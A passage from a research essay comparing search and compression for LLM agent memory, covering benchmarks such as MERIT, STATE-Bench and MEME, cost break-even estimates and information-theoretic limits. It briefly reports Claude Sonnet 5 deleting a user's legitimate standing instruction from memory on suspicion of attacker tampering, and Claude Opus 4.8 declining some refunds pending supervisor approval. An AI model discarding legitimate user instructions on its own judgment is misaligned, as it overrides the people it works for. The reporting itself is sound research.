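*MemArbiter* (2026) uses the term "Memory-Action Gap" for this kind of failure, in which the information is available but doesn't guide what the agent does. But MERIT's figure doesn't show that the agents knew the right value and ignored it. The search results often included the old value too, and Mishra and Mishra didn't ask the agents which one was current. An agent that issued the old refund might also have given the old amount if asked, in which case a recall test could have caught the error.

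The tests that needed several facts give better evidence of a separate problem. Even with full replay, where the agent had every fact and no outdated versions, it failed to use at least one of them in up to half of the episodes, depending on the subject area. It often acted only on the facts closest to the wording of the task. A benchmark that asked about each fact separately would miss this, though one that asked for all of them together might catch it.

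Making an agent act on a changed fact is also a stricter test than asking it a question about that fact. An answer on LongMemEval can mention both the old fact and the new one, but an agent issuing a refund has to choose one amount.

### Corrupted memory and cost

Mishra and Mishra also added outdated, contradictory or irrelevant records to memory in the customer support tasks, at rates of 10% and 30%. Only outdated records at the 30% rate caused statistically reliable harm, lowering the hybrid's success by 25 points. The fact store lost up to 20 points, but this result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The fact store lost at most 5 points when it used hand-written patterns, which rejected many of the corrupted records.

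The hybrid had trouble with outdated information even without deliberate corruption. On the pilot's tests of changed facts, it scored 50–80%, against 75–100% for the fact store alone, because its search brought back values that the store had replaced. Combining search with distilled notes did help in Mnemon and Anthropic's wiki, but Mnemon checks for outdated passages first, whereas MERIT's hybrid left the agent to choose between old and new values.

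To compare costs, Mishra and Mishra divided the gain in success by the extra spending:

gain per dollar = (success with memory − success without) / (cost with memory − cost without)

On the easiest customer support tasks, an episode cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the fact store and $0.00126 with full replay. The fact store raised success from 0% to 100% for an extra $0.0002, while full replay added four times as much to the cost. The fact store also gave the best value in personal assistance, while retrieval gave the best value in IT operations. Across the three areas, the best method's gain per dollar was 2.7 to 3.9 times that of full replay.

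Each of these amounts is a small fraction of a cent, so one wrong refund would outweigh the savings from thousands of episodes. Replaying several months of history would cost far more.

### STATE-Bench

STATE-Bench, which Microsoft released in May 2026, tests whether an agent can follow a business procedure. *Introducing STATE-Bench* argues that customer support agents fail because they carry out procedures badly, and that remembering a fact from a long chat does little to prevent this. The benchmark has 450 tasks, split equally among travel, customer support and shopping. In each task, the agent uses a database and software tools to help a simulated customer, who provides details only when asked. To change a booking, the agent might have to find it, check the customer's eligibility and the company's policy, calculate a fee and get the customer's approval.

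The agent attempts each task five times. Besides its average success rate, STATE-Bench reports three other measures:

- the share of tasks it completes on all five attempts
- the average cost per task
- the quality of the conversation, which an LLM judge rates from 1 to 5, considering such things as how much effort the customer had to make

The five-attempt measure is demanding: an agent with an 80% chance of completing a task succeeds five times in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), if its attempts are independent. In Microsoft's baseline, GPT-5.1 without memory succeeded on all five attempts for fewer than half of the tasks overall and only about 30% of the travel tasks.

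This baseline is very different from MERIT's 0%. Each STATE-Bench task is self-contained, so a capable and consistent enough model could pass it without memory. Memory can help by supplying lessons from similar tasks. To test this, Microsoft's *STATE-Bench* (2026), the project's code repository, includes a separate track that provides records of training tasks. The benchmark therefore measures learning from experience rather than memory of what a particular person said months ago.

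Microsoft sells a memory service that extracts procedures from earlier attempts, recording when to use each one and which steps to take. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) reports an improvement of about 5% on STATE-Bench and Tau-Bench, another test of agents using tools. The baseline is an agent without such memory, so the result doesn't show whether searching the original records would have helped as much.

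### Working out why a task failed

The main objection to testing actions is that success depends on planning and tool use as well as memory. An agent that issues the wrong refund may have failed to store the amount, failed to find it, chosen an outdated amount or used the refund tool incorrectly. The final database looks the same in each case. Recall questions are less realistic, but a wrong answer has fewer possible causes.

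A leak check shows that an agent couldn't have succeeded without memory, but it doesn't explain why an agent failed. To find out, testers can rerun the task with the correct fact supplied, much as Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the evidence sessions.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both recall and tool use in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*. The main test in their benchmark, PraxisMemBench, follows 20 simulated users through 25 sessions each. With the correct memory, the agent answered 99.3% of recall questions but completed only 83.9% of tool tasks, so about 16% of the tool tasks failed for reasons other than missing information. With keyword search supplying the memory, the agent completed only 15.1% of tool tasks, so most of its failures in that condition came from not having the right information.

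Testers can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing what they give the agent. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), which studies whether agents act on users' preferences, first gives the agent the original passage and then, if it still fails, a plain statement of the preference. For Priya, the passage would be her remark about leaving a restaurant before dessert, and the statement would be "Priya dislikes noisy places". If the passage is enough, the search was at fault. If only the statement helps, the agent didn't understand the passage. If neither helps, the agent had the preference but didn't apply it.

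Distilled facts need another check, because the system may have lost the information before any search. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) takes the messages that support an answer, finds the notes a system made from them and gives those notes to the answering model. If the model does worse than it would with the original messages, the system lost something useful when it wrote the notes. If the model does better than it does when the system searches for notes itself, the search failed to return the right ones. The paper uses this method on recall questions from BEAM, but it should work for tasks too.

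Sometimes the fact an agent needs was never in the conversation history. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), agents completed only 15.0–23.7% of tasks that depended on a rule they should have asked the user about earlier. Supplying the rule raised success to 82.5–96.7%. Neither search nor compression could have closed this gap, even though it looks like a memory failure.

An agent may also remember a fact and decide not to act on it. In MERIT's tests of changed refunds, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75% with full replay, compared with 100% for the three models in the main experiment. It quoted the remembered amounts but declined to issue some refunds without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was what the user had said. Mishra and Mishra say this may be the right behaviour in a real company, though it counts as a failure in MERIT.

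Letta reports a clearer mistake by a model on Context-Bench V2, a private benchmark that separately tests whether a model finds a memory and whether it follows it. Claude Sonnet 5 deleted a legitimate standing instruction from its memory because it suspected that an attacker had put it there. Better search would not have prevented this, but a reliable record of who gave the instruction might have.

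### How search and compression rank on tasks

Qin and colleagues also tested the same memory systems on recall questions and tool tasks. The last column scores how well the agent used procedures from earlier sessions during the tool tasks:

| System | Recall questions | Tool tasks | Use of procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 22.1% | 15.1% | 30.9 |
| Embedding retrieval | 20.7% | 16.1% | 36.3 |
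| Claude Code's own memory | 15.7% | 22.4% | 46.5 |
| Hermes's own memory | 10.7% | 26.3% | 54.5 |
| A-Mem | 7.1% | 17.5% | 42.7 |
| MemOS | 3.6% | 19.1% | 56.3 |
| Mem0 | 2.1% | 12.4% | 47.9 |
| Zep | 1.4% | 18.4% | 39.2 |
| OpenClaw's own memory | 1.4% | 15.1% | 24.9 |
| ReMe | 0.0% | 13.3% | 30.0 |

Both simple searches beat all eight memory systems on recall questions, but five of the eight beat both searches on tool tasks. Someone choosing a system by its recall score would have rejected Hermes, the best in the table at completing tool tasks.

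The search methods lead on recall more convincingly than most of the memory systems lead on tool tasks. Judging from the scores, there were about 205 tool tasks, so MemOS completed only about six more than embedding retrieval, while Hermes completed about 21 more. The systems also differ in ways other than compression, so the table can't show that compression caused the reversal.

The procedure scores offer a possible explanation. Six of the eight memory systems beat both searches on this measure, but only three did on the use of personal information. Qin and colleagues designed later requests to leave out procedures the user had already explained, so a search has little wording to match. A memory system that stores a procedure as one note may also return all its steps, while a search may return only some.

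Tasks can also expose agents that assume remembered information is still current, an error that recall tests rarely measure. LongMemEval treats the latest version of a fact in the history as correct, but the fact may have changed since the last conversation. *Momento* (2026), which tests agents on customer service tasks across several sessions, found that this assumption was the main reason agents failed. An agent about to change a flight should check the current booking, even if it remembers the last conversation well. A dated message at least shows how old the information is, but a distilled fact such as "seat 14C" doesn't unless the system stores a date with it.

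## When compression can beat search in principle

Most experiments so far changed several things at once, so they can't settle whether search or compression works better. A result from information theory narrows the question by showing what a benchmark has to limit before compression can have an advantage. Wang used the same result to explain why adding an index to the raw record loses no information.

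### Why an unlimited reader doesn't need compression

Let X be the history, Q the question, A the correct answer, and M a compressed version of X that a system wrote before it knew Q. I(A; X | Q) is the number of bits X reveals about the answer to a reader who already knows the question. The total that X and M reveal together can be added up in either order:

I(A; X, M | Q) = I(A; X | Q) + I(A; M | X, Q)

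I(A; X, M | Q) = I(A; M | Q) + I(A; X | M, Q)

The last term in the first line is zero. M came from X alone, so it tells a reader who has X nothing new. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(A; M | Q) = I(A; X | Q) − I(A; X | M, Q)

The subtracted term is the information about the answer that compression lost. It can't be negative, so M never carries more information about A than X does, a result known as the data-processing inequality. The note "Priya cycles to work" loses nothing needed to answer "How do I get to work?" but everything needed to answer "Which train did I use to take?" *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the inequality to agents that keep only a summary. Such an agent's beliefs are a blend of all the histories that could have produced the same summary. For example, a note that Priya once commuted by train fits both a 7:40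 and an 8:10 departure.

A reader with no limits could write M from the raw record after the question arrives, then answer from M. Compressing in advance can therefore beat search only if the reader has limited tokens, steps, time, money or skill. A benchmark that imposes none of these limits can't show an advantage for compression, however good the compression is.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that takes such limits into account. Let V be the set of readers we allow, and let H_V(A | X) be the average error of the best reader in V when it predicts A from X, measured in bits. The usable information in X is the reduction in error that X makes possible:

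I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | X)

If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals the ordinary measure, which processing can't increase. Processing can increase usable information when V is restricted. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting it creates usable information. Distilling a long history can also create usable information for a reader limited to 8,000 tokens.

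Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about learning in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules update a grid of cells, and an observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by simulating the rules. An observer with limited computing power does better by learning which shapes recur and how they move. "Priya avoids crowds and noise" is useful in a similar way because it saves the reader from rediscovering the pattern. The analogy is loose, since Finzi and colleagues measure what a model absorbs in training and say this doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

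Limits on steps and skill can matter even when the whole history fits in the context window. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested SOMEM, a system in which a model writes linked documents about each topic and keeps them alongside the original messages. On LoCoMo, GPT-6 Luna answered 84.2% of questions correctly from the full conversation and 89.0% with SOMEM, which let it search and read over about five calls. Hiding the topic documents lowered the SOMEM score to 86.0%, and hiding the original messages lowered it to 80.3%. Writing the documents in advance therefore added about three points, and searching the raw messages over several rounds scored higher than reading the full conversation once.

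### A question with 400 relevant passages

Suppose Priya's history has grown to 10 million tokens. She mentions how her journey to work went in 400 passages of about 100 tokens each, and now asks how many times she arrived late. The read budget is 8,000 tokens. A search system can read at most 80 of the passages, a fifth of the total, even if it finds them perfectly and the instructions take up no space. A system that kept a running tally only has to read "late on 137 of 400 journeys", about ten tokens.

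The budget has to cover everything the system reads to answer the question. If it applied to each step separately, a search agent could read 80 passages, write down the count, discard the text and repeat this four more times. The agent would then be compressing the history itself, with the advantage of knowing the question. A search tool that returns the number of matches without showing them would also get around the budget, but only if Priya always describes being late in the same words.

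Even with a strict budget, search may not need all 400 passages. If it reads 80 at random, the share of late journeys in the sample has a standard error of at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) = 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. Because the sample is a fifth of all the passages, a standard correction lowers this to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell Priya that she is late about a third of the time, and a benchmark that accepted this answer would give the tally little advantage. Sampling fails on three kinds of question:

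- **Exact counts.** An error of 5 points is 20 journeys out of 400.
- **Latest states.** A random sample includes the most recent passage only one time in five. A search that sorts by date can find it easily, so the harder case is a state that depends on many changes, such as what Priya owes a colleague after 400 small loans and repayments.
- **Rare exceptions.** If Priya turned back and went home on three of the 400 days, the sample has a 49% chance of including at least one of them and less than a 1% chance of including all three.

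Most search systems also return the passages closest to the question rather than a random sample, so a search about being late will favour passages that mention lateness. The estimate would be too high, and reading more of the top results might not correct it.

Researchers who study questions about whole document collections have found the same limit. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, note that a system can't reliably name the youngest of a set of job candidates unless it checks every CV. A system that retrieves a fixed number of passages can't answer a question that needs more sources than that. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark of such questions, which ask for counts, extremes, sorted lists and top-ranked items.

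Search may still be able to answer a question that requires many passages. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) introduces 362 questions about 45 research papers, and the longest answer has 29 items. At 100 tokens per item, the evidence for that answer would take up 2,900 tokens. This fits easily within Priya's 8,000-token budget, though finding all 29 items could still be difficult.

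A tally is also not always small. Counting up to 400 takes nine bits, but to count how many *different* cafés Priya has stopped at, the system must remember which ones it has already counted. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, shows that in the worst case an exact count of distinct items needs memory proportional to their number or to the length of the record, though an approximate count needs far less.

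### One detail that a summary drops

Search can beat compression when a question needs only one passage. Suppose Priya mentioned the code for the office bicycle shed once, four years ago, and asks for it today. A search for "bicycle shed code" finds the passage and uses 100 tokens of its 8,000-token budget. The full history contains 100,000 passages of 100 tokens each, but an 8,000-token summary has room for only about 800 facts of ten tokens each. The summary probably leaves out the code unless its writer had a reason to expect the question.

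*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* describes this situation as a game. Alice has a list of n bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. If Alice has to send a single message before she knows which bit he wants, its length must be proportional to n, even if she may use randomness and Bob may sometimes be wrong. If Bob can speak first, he needs only about log₂ n bits to name the position.

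For a million independent yes-or-no details, Bob's request takes 20 bits. Alice's advance message takes a million bits if he must always be right, and about 531,000 if he may be wrong 10% of the time. Real conversations are easier to compress because they contain repetition and their details aren't independent. But no writing method can get around these limits for details that nothing else in the history would predict, such as a door code.

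The tally has a milder version of the same weakness, because someone has to decide in advance what to count. A system that counted late arrivals may not have counted punctures. Koshorek and colleagues' system uses 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions to choose a list of attributes, then records their values for every document in a database. When a question concerns a rare attribute that isn't on the list, one version of the system uses the database to narrow down the documents and then searches their text.

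Keeping the raw record as well as the tallies covers both cases, but it requires storing the text. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends this for any agent that runs for more than a few sessions.

### How many questions it takes to recover the cost of writing

When both methods can answer a question, compression may still be cheaper. The earlier break-even formula, with W as the cost of writing and s and d as the costs per question of search and of notes, gives the number of questions needed:

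N = W / (s − d)

Suppose the writer processes all 10 million tokens once, and the notes reduce the reading per question from 50,000 tokens to 5,000. Then N is 10,000,000 / 45,000, or about 222.

Fifty thousand tokens is realistic for a search agent because each call usually resends what earlier calls retrieved. In Fu and colleagues' tests on LoCoMo, models processed an average of 49,000 to 99,000 tokens per question, several times the length of the conversation they were searching.

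The calculation assumes that every token costs the same, that writing the notes costs nothing beyond reading the history, that there is no discount for cached text, and that the answers are equally good. The first three assumptions make a large difference:

| Change to the assumptions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| None | 222 |
| Two-thirds of the search agent's reading comes from a cache at a 90% discount | about 660 |
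| Writing uses as many tokens as Mem0 did, and output costs six times as much as input | about 1,630 |
| Writing uses as many tokens as Mem0 did, but a cheaper model does it | about 380 |
| Search reads 8,000 tokens per question | about 3,330 |
| Search reads 5,000 tokens or fewer | never |

The caching row uses Fu and colleagues' finding that 66.3% of input tokens, counting both writing and answering, came from the cache. The Mem0 rows use measurements by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit. Their extraction model read 122.6 million tokens and wrote 41.6 million for 500 histories averaging 101,600 tokens, or about 2.4 tokens read and 0.8 written per token of history. The cheaper-model row uses the prices of the two models in their study.

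Writers that reorganise their notes cost much more. Fu and colleagues spent $118.85 building SOMEM's memory for the ten LoCoMo conversations, roughly 700 times the price of reading them once. Answering cost about 7 cents more per question. A 90% discount on cached input would have lowered the total for writing and answering from $229.73 to $96.33.

Even then, SOMEM's notes didn't reduce how much the model had to read. Its final prompt averaged 18,600 tokens with the topic documents and 4,700 without them. If s − d is negative, writing notes never saves tokens overall and can help only by improving the answers.

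*MemoryCPT* (2026) reports that its memory system costs 2.6 cents for a single question but about 0.06 cents per question when 50 to 100 questions share the same memory. The system saves money only if search would have cost more for the same questions.

At one session of 3,000 tokens a day, Priya would take about nine years to produce 10 million tokens, and she would probably ask more than the 222 questions needed for compression to break even. Benchmarks include far fewer questions. BEAM has 20 for each of its 10-million-token histories, so writing the memory takes 500,000 tokens per question and saves 45,000. A benchmark that reported total token use on this basis would make compression look more wasteful than it probably is in real use.

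Users may also care more about response time than token use. With SOMEM, answering a LoCoMo question took about 20 seconds. A system can write its notes overnight, so compression that shortens the wait could be worthwhile even if it never saves money.

### A rate-distortion account

Rate-distortion theory studies the trade-off between the size of a compressed signal (the rate) and the errors it causes (the distortion). In July 2026, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, applied it to four fields that rarely cite one another: trimming a model's internal cache of text it has read, shortening prompts, designing models with a fixed-size internal state, and agent memory. In each field, a method chooses M to make the expected error as small as possible while keeping the size of M within a budget of B bits. No method can do better than

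error rate ≥ (H(A | Q) − B − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers)

where H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, once the question is known. If there are 1,024 equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 10 bits, and a 4-bit memory must be wrong at least half the time.

This limit hardly matters for a single known question, because a memory of 8,000 tokens can encode more than 100,000 bits and few answers need more than a few hundred. The difficulty is preparing for many questions at once. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that not knowing the question uses up about H(Q) bits of the budget, where H(Q) is the number of bits needed to specify the question.

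This estimate is far too low. With a million independent yes-or-no details, H(Q) is 20 bits, so the estimate implies that a 21-bit memory could answer any question about them. The game between Alice and Bob shows that the memory required is actually proportional to the number of details. Twenty bits are enough to specify one question, but a memory written before the question is known has to hold the answers to every possible question.

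*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) uses the same theory to work out when a system can safely treat two histories as one. For a given question, histories can share a memory state if a single response is good enough for all of them. A history in which Priya drives and one in which she cycles can share a state when the question is about her job, but not when the agent has to tell her when to leave. Checking histories in pairs isn't enough. If the acceptable responses are a or b for one history, b or c for another, and a or c for a third, every pair has a response in common but all three don't.

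Similarity between the descriptions of two histories is a poor guide to whether they can share a memory state. On LoCoMo, it had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with whether pieces of evidence were compatible. With the same budget at answer time, choosing evidence by description recovered 66% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 83% for the paper's own method, DeMem. But DeMem selects a memory state after receiving the question, and its budget limits what the model can use when it answers, not what the system stores. The result therefore supports careful selection more than compression in advance.

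### Four predictions and COMPACT-Bench

Colaco and Lahjouji argue that two methods with the same memory size and average accuracy can still fail on different questions. Much depends on whether a method can recover what it discarded and whether it knows the question when it decides what to keep. They make one prediction for each field:

- **Internal cache:** when a model drops the text it has paid least attention to, its recall of a planted fact collapses once the budget falls below that fact's share of attention.
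- **Prompts:** shortening a prompt with the question in view allows more compression at the same accuracy, by an amount equal to the extra information it keeps about the answer.
- **Fixed-size state:** recall drops suddenly when the number of facts exceeds what the state can hold, whereas a model that can look back at all the text declines gradually.
- **Agent memory:** when an agent repeatedly replaces its memory with a summary, errors grow faster than the number of summaries. An agent that can search an archive shows no such growth.

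The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to test the predictions about the internal cache and agent memory. In the agent test, the model read a document containing 12 facts in chunks. One version repeatedly overwrote its memory with a summary, and the other kept every chunk and retrieved the relevant one for each question. Recall was about 0.95 for the version that kept every chunk, however often the model summarised, and between 0.33 and 0.56 for the version that kept only a summary.

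This supports keeping an archive, but not the prediction that errors accelerate. Colaco and Lahjouji report that the summaries lost roughly half the facts at every frequency, though the most frequent summarising did worst. Errors can't accelerate indefinitely, since an agent has a limited number of facts to lose. In Zahn and Chana's experiment with project decisions, the second summary lost more than the first, but the third lost less than the second. All 12 questions in the new test also asked for a single stored value, which favours search.

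Colaco and Lahjouji describe the two versions as having the same average budget, but the archive held the entire document. The budgets match only if the archive doesn't count. This matters for COMPACT-Bench, the benchmark they propose, because it would count all retained memory, in bytes per token of history. Each method would receive a curve of accuracy against memory size instead of a single score, reported together with response time and cost. The benchmark would also add three kinds of test:

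- whether a method can predict which facts it has lost
- whether it can recover discarded evidence when a later question needs it
- whether its confidence matches its accuracy after compression

These tests would reveal failures that don't show up in an average score. An agent that can detect gaps in its notes can search the record or decline to answer. COMPACT-Bench would also avoid questions that share distinctive words with their evidence, and measure how errors build up when a system compresses its memory many times.

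Its measure of size suits a model's internal cache, which takes up scarce space on a graphics chip, better than it suits conversations. Ten million tokens of text take up about 40 megabytes, which cost almost nothing to store. Colaco and Lahjouji themselves note that the bottleneck for agent memory is what the model can read. Counting stored bytes would penalize Priya's raw record for its size, but it would not penalize an agent for reading all 400 passages about her commute. A limit on tokens read per question would penalize the agent's reading and not the size of the record.

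## Which questions reward distilled facts and schemas

A limit on reading makes no difference when one short passage answers the question. Whether compression can beat search therefore depends on how much evidence a question needs, and whether its wording leads there. BEAM's ten abilities describe what a system has to do with the evidence. The table below sorts questions by how hard the evidence is to find and read:

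| What the question demands | Example | Better method in principle | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated detail | Which train did I use to take? | Search | The wording leads to the passage, and notes may leave it out |
| The current value of a changed fact | How do I get to work? | Compression, narrowly | Old and new messages both match, though search can sort them by date |
| A total over many sessions | How often was I late this year? | Compression, if it kept the right tally | The evidence may not fit in the read budget |
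| A constraint the question doesn't mention | Can you suggest a birthday cake? (The user has a nut allergy.) | Compression | Nothing in the request prompts a search for allergies |
| An unstated rule applied to a new case | Can you book my train for Thursday? | Compression, if the evidence is scattered | No passage states the rule, so the system has to infer it |

Existing results support some of these expectations. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, RAW-RAG's search of the raw record tied on LongMemEval-S with Memora, a system that processes conversations in advance. They did well on different questions:

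| Question type | RAW-RAG | Memora |
|---|---|---|
| Single session, user's statement | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Single session, assistant's statement | 98.2% | 78.6% |
| Single session, preference | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Multi-session | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| Knowledge update | 91.0% | 97.4% |
| Temporal reasoning | 81.5% | 89.5% |
| Overall | 87.5% | 87.4% |

RAW-RAG's search did better than Memora when the evidence was in one session, leading by about 11 questions on the assistant's statements and five on preferences. Memora led by about 11 questions on time and five on changed facts. Search can do well on preferences because LongMemEval's preference questions usually name their subject. A question about a photography setup, for example, gives the search enough to find the message about a Sony camera.

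### How little room popular benchmarks leave

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, compared 11 memory systems with naive retrieval one question at a time. They call the share of questions that only the memory system gets right its memory benefit, and the share that only naive retrieval gets right its memory tax. The other questions cancel out, so

memory system's accuracy − naive retrieval's accuracy = benefit − tax

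On LongMemEval-S, a memory system called SimpleMem scored 73.6% and naive retrieval scored 77.6%. SimpleMem missed questions that naive retrieval answered correctly in 12.0% of cases (its tax), so it must have correctly answered questions that naive retrieval missed in 8.0% (its benefit). One question that only SimpleMem answered correctly asks whether the user fixed a fence or trimmed the goats' hooves first. On the same day, the user had described one job as three weeks ago and the other as about two weeks ago. SimpleMem had already converted the first into a date. Naive retrieval found both messages, but the model chose the wrong job.

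He and colleagues also ran simpler baselines. The crudest takes the two rarest words in the question and returns passages that contain both, followed by passages that contain either. These are the scores with Qwen3.6-27B as the answering model:

| What the model reads | LongMemEval-S | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 9.0% | 25.6% | 3.8% |
| Passages with the two rarest words | 46.2% | 39.5% | 20.4% |
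| Naive retrieval | 77.6% | 46.8% | 28.6% |
| Naive retrieval, with a second round if needed | 81.4% | 48.7% | 33.1% |
| Best of the 11 memory systems | 79.4% | 50.2% | 33.3% |
| The full history | 68.4% | 45.4% | 28.7% |
| Only the correct evidence | 84.6% | 72.9% | not tested |

On LongMemEval-S, two rounds of retrieval scored within about 3 points of what the model scored when given exactly the right evidence. Notes could exceed that second score only by making the evidence easier to use, as SimpleMem's dates did. LoCoMo is also easy to search. Matching two rare words scored 58.8% with less than 3% of the text, and naive retrieval scored 75.3%.

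A low retrieval score doesn't necessarily mean that compression has room to help. Every method did badly on MINT-Eval, which tests whether a system can keep many similar and changing facts apart. Compression looks more promising on PersonaMem-v2. Each question offers four possible replies, so guessing scores about 25%, and the right reply often depends on a preference the user only implied. Scores were 24 points higher with the correct evidence than with two rounds of retrieval, so much of the difficulty lies in finding that evidence. The memory systems closed very little of this gap.

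Across three benchmarks and three answering models, the 11 systems beat two-round retrieval in nine of 99 comparisons, none of them on LongMemEval-S. To make the comparison fair, He and colleagues let most of the systems read at least as large a share of their own store as naive retrieval read of the raw record. But an equal share of a smaller store is less text, so this rule may have disadvantaged the systems that compressed most.

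Searching the original text alongside SimpleMem's notes raised its LongMemEval-S score from 73.6% to 82.8%. The tax fell to 5.2%, and the benefit, calculated as before, rose to 10.4%. On PersonaMem-v2, the same change raised MemoryOS's score from 48.2% to 53.0%, higher than every method in the table except using the correct evidence. The notes contributed something that search missed, but they worked best when the system could also search the original text.

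### When a fact changes

Bronsdon argued against keeping outdated facts by citing scores of 0.21 for only adding to memory and 0.31 for having no memory. Those scores come from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). They were measured on a simulated agent that chose software tools without a language model, and only in the phase when the previously correct tool had become the wrong one.

Simple replacement also scored 0.21 because that agent saved a tool only after succeeding with it, so the old entry stayed in place while the agent kept choosing the wrong tool. TEPA, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, scored 0.95. It withdraws an entry after repeated contrary evidence and keeps it in an archive. In conversation, by contrast, a user who says "I've sold the car" gives the new fact directly.

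Zhou and colleagues also simulated changing user preferences. When the preferences reversed, adding new memories without deleting old ones scored 0.14, compared with 0.84 for no memory and 0.87 for TEPA. Over the whole simulation, TEPA was no better than no memory. The simulation shows that outdated preferences can do harm, but it doesn't show much benefit from remembering preferences.

The test closest to conversation used a language model and a 6,000-token list of facts from MemoryAgentBench. Replacing old facts raised the score from 0.58 to 0.89, and TEPA's more elaborate method did not raise it further. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) introduced the benchmark in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. Its conflict test pairs true facts with rewritten versions and numbers them, and the agent is told to trust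 the higher-numbered version. Some questions require one fact, such as the country where a tool was created, while others require a chain of facts, such as the place where someone's spouse died.

Hu and colleagues tested the full 262,000-token version with GPT-4o-mini, alongside tests of learning from examples and understanding long texts:

| What the model reads | Labelling new examples | Summarising a novel (F1) | Detective novel questions | Conflicts, one fact | Conflicts, chain of facts |
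|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 128,000 tokens | 82.0% | 28.9 | 63.4% | 45% | 5% |
| Results of a keyword search | 75.4% | 19.0 | 52.1% | 48% | 3% |
| HippoRAG 2's linked passages | 61.4% | 14.6 | 57.7% | 54% | 5% |
| MemGPT's memory | 67.6% | 2.5 | 42.3% | 28% | 3% |
| Mem0's extracted facts | 32.4% | 4.8 | 36.6% | 18% | 2% |

Mem0 is designed to replace old facts, but it did much worse than keyword search on questions about conflicting facts. Part of the reason may be that Hu and colleagues fed it text in chunks of 4,096 tokens to save money, while keyword search used chunks of 512 on this test. Every method failed on questions that required chaining facts together. A stronger reasoning model, o4-mini, answered 80% of these correctly when the text was 6,000 tokens long but only 14% when it was 32,000, even though both lengths fit in its context window.

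Updating or deleting stored facts hardly matters on LoCoMo. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* examined 33,902 decisions that Mem0 made while writing notes from LoCoMo conversations, and only 4.4% were to update or delete a fact. When the researchers made Mem0 only add facts, its score rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. Few facts in LoCoMo change, so a system gains little from tracking changes and can lose information through a wrong update.

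### Changes that affect other facts

*MEME* (2026) tests changes that affect a fact without mentioning it. In one example of its "cascade" questions, a user says they will switch to Thrynexol if they develop high blood pressure. They later report high blood pressure, and the system must then say which medication they take. In "absence" questions, a change makes the old answer unreliable but no rule supplies a new one, so the system should say it is uncertain. For both types, a system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change.

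The benchmark has 100 histories of about 35,000 tokens and uses invented names so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. All the methods below use GPT-4.1-mini. In MD-flat, a simple memory system, the model keeps its notes in one text file.

| Task | Full history | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Mem0 | MD-flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a detail exactly | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 94% |
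| Combine three facts | 27% | 5% | 33% | 35% | 45% |
| List a fact's past values in order | 69% | 16% | 46% | 43% | 77% |
| Stop reporting a deleted fact | 45% | 27% | 17% | 21% | 25% |
| Cascade | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Absence | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

MD-flat did better than either search method at combining facts and listing their past values, and only slightly worse at repeating a detail. This fits the argument for compression, although a single file can hold much of a 35,000-token history.

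Using Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-4.1-mini to write MD-flat's notes partly solved the cascade and absence questions, at about 23 times the baseline cost. In one case, Claude worked out the consequence of a change as soon as the change arrived and stored the new value, so a single search could find it. This is the clearest advantage for compression on changed facts. But strong models can also work out most cascades from the original messages when given the right ones. An agent could search for the medication, find the rule about blood pressure and then search for blood pressure. *MEME* did not test this kind of search on the raw record.

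Marking also affects how much a changed fact matters. LongMemEval accepts an answer that gives both the old and the new value. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, penalise the old one. Their benchmark is also called Memora, like the memory system. It scores an answer by

FAMA = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

where P is the share of required facts the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of required and outdated facts together. Suppose a question has three required facts and one outdated one. An answer that includes all four has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 0.25, so it scores 0.75.

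*HEAMS* (2026), another memory benchmark, is stricter about deletion. An agent fails if it reveals a deleted value, even while saying that the user deleted it. An agent that searches a raw record would find both the value and the request to delete it, so it also needs to hide or erase the original message.

### Totals over many sessions

Uddin and colleagues counted how many earlier sessions a system has to consider to answer each question:

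| Benchmark | Average sessions per question | Most sessions for any question |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 1.3 | 15 |
| LongMemEval | 1.9 | 6 |
| Memora, histories of weeks | 5.3 | 26 |
| Memora, histories of months | 17.3 | 99 |
| Memora, quarterly histories | 28.4 | 309 |

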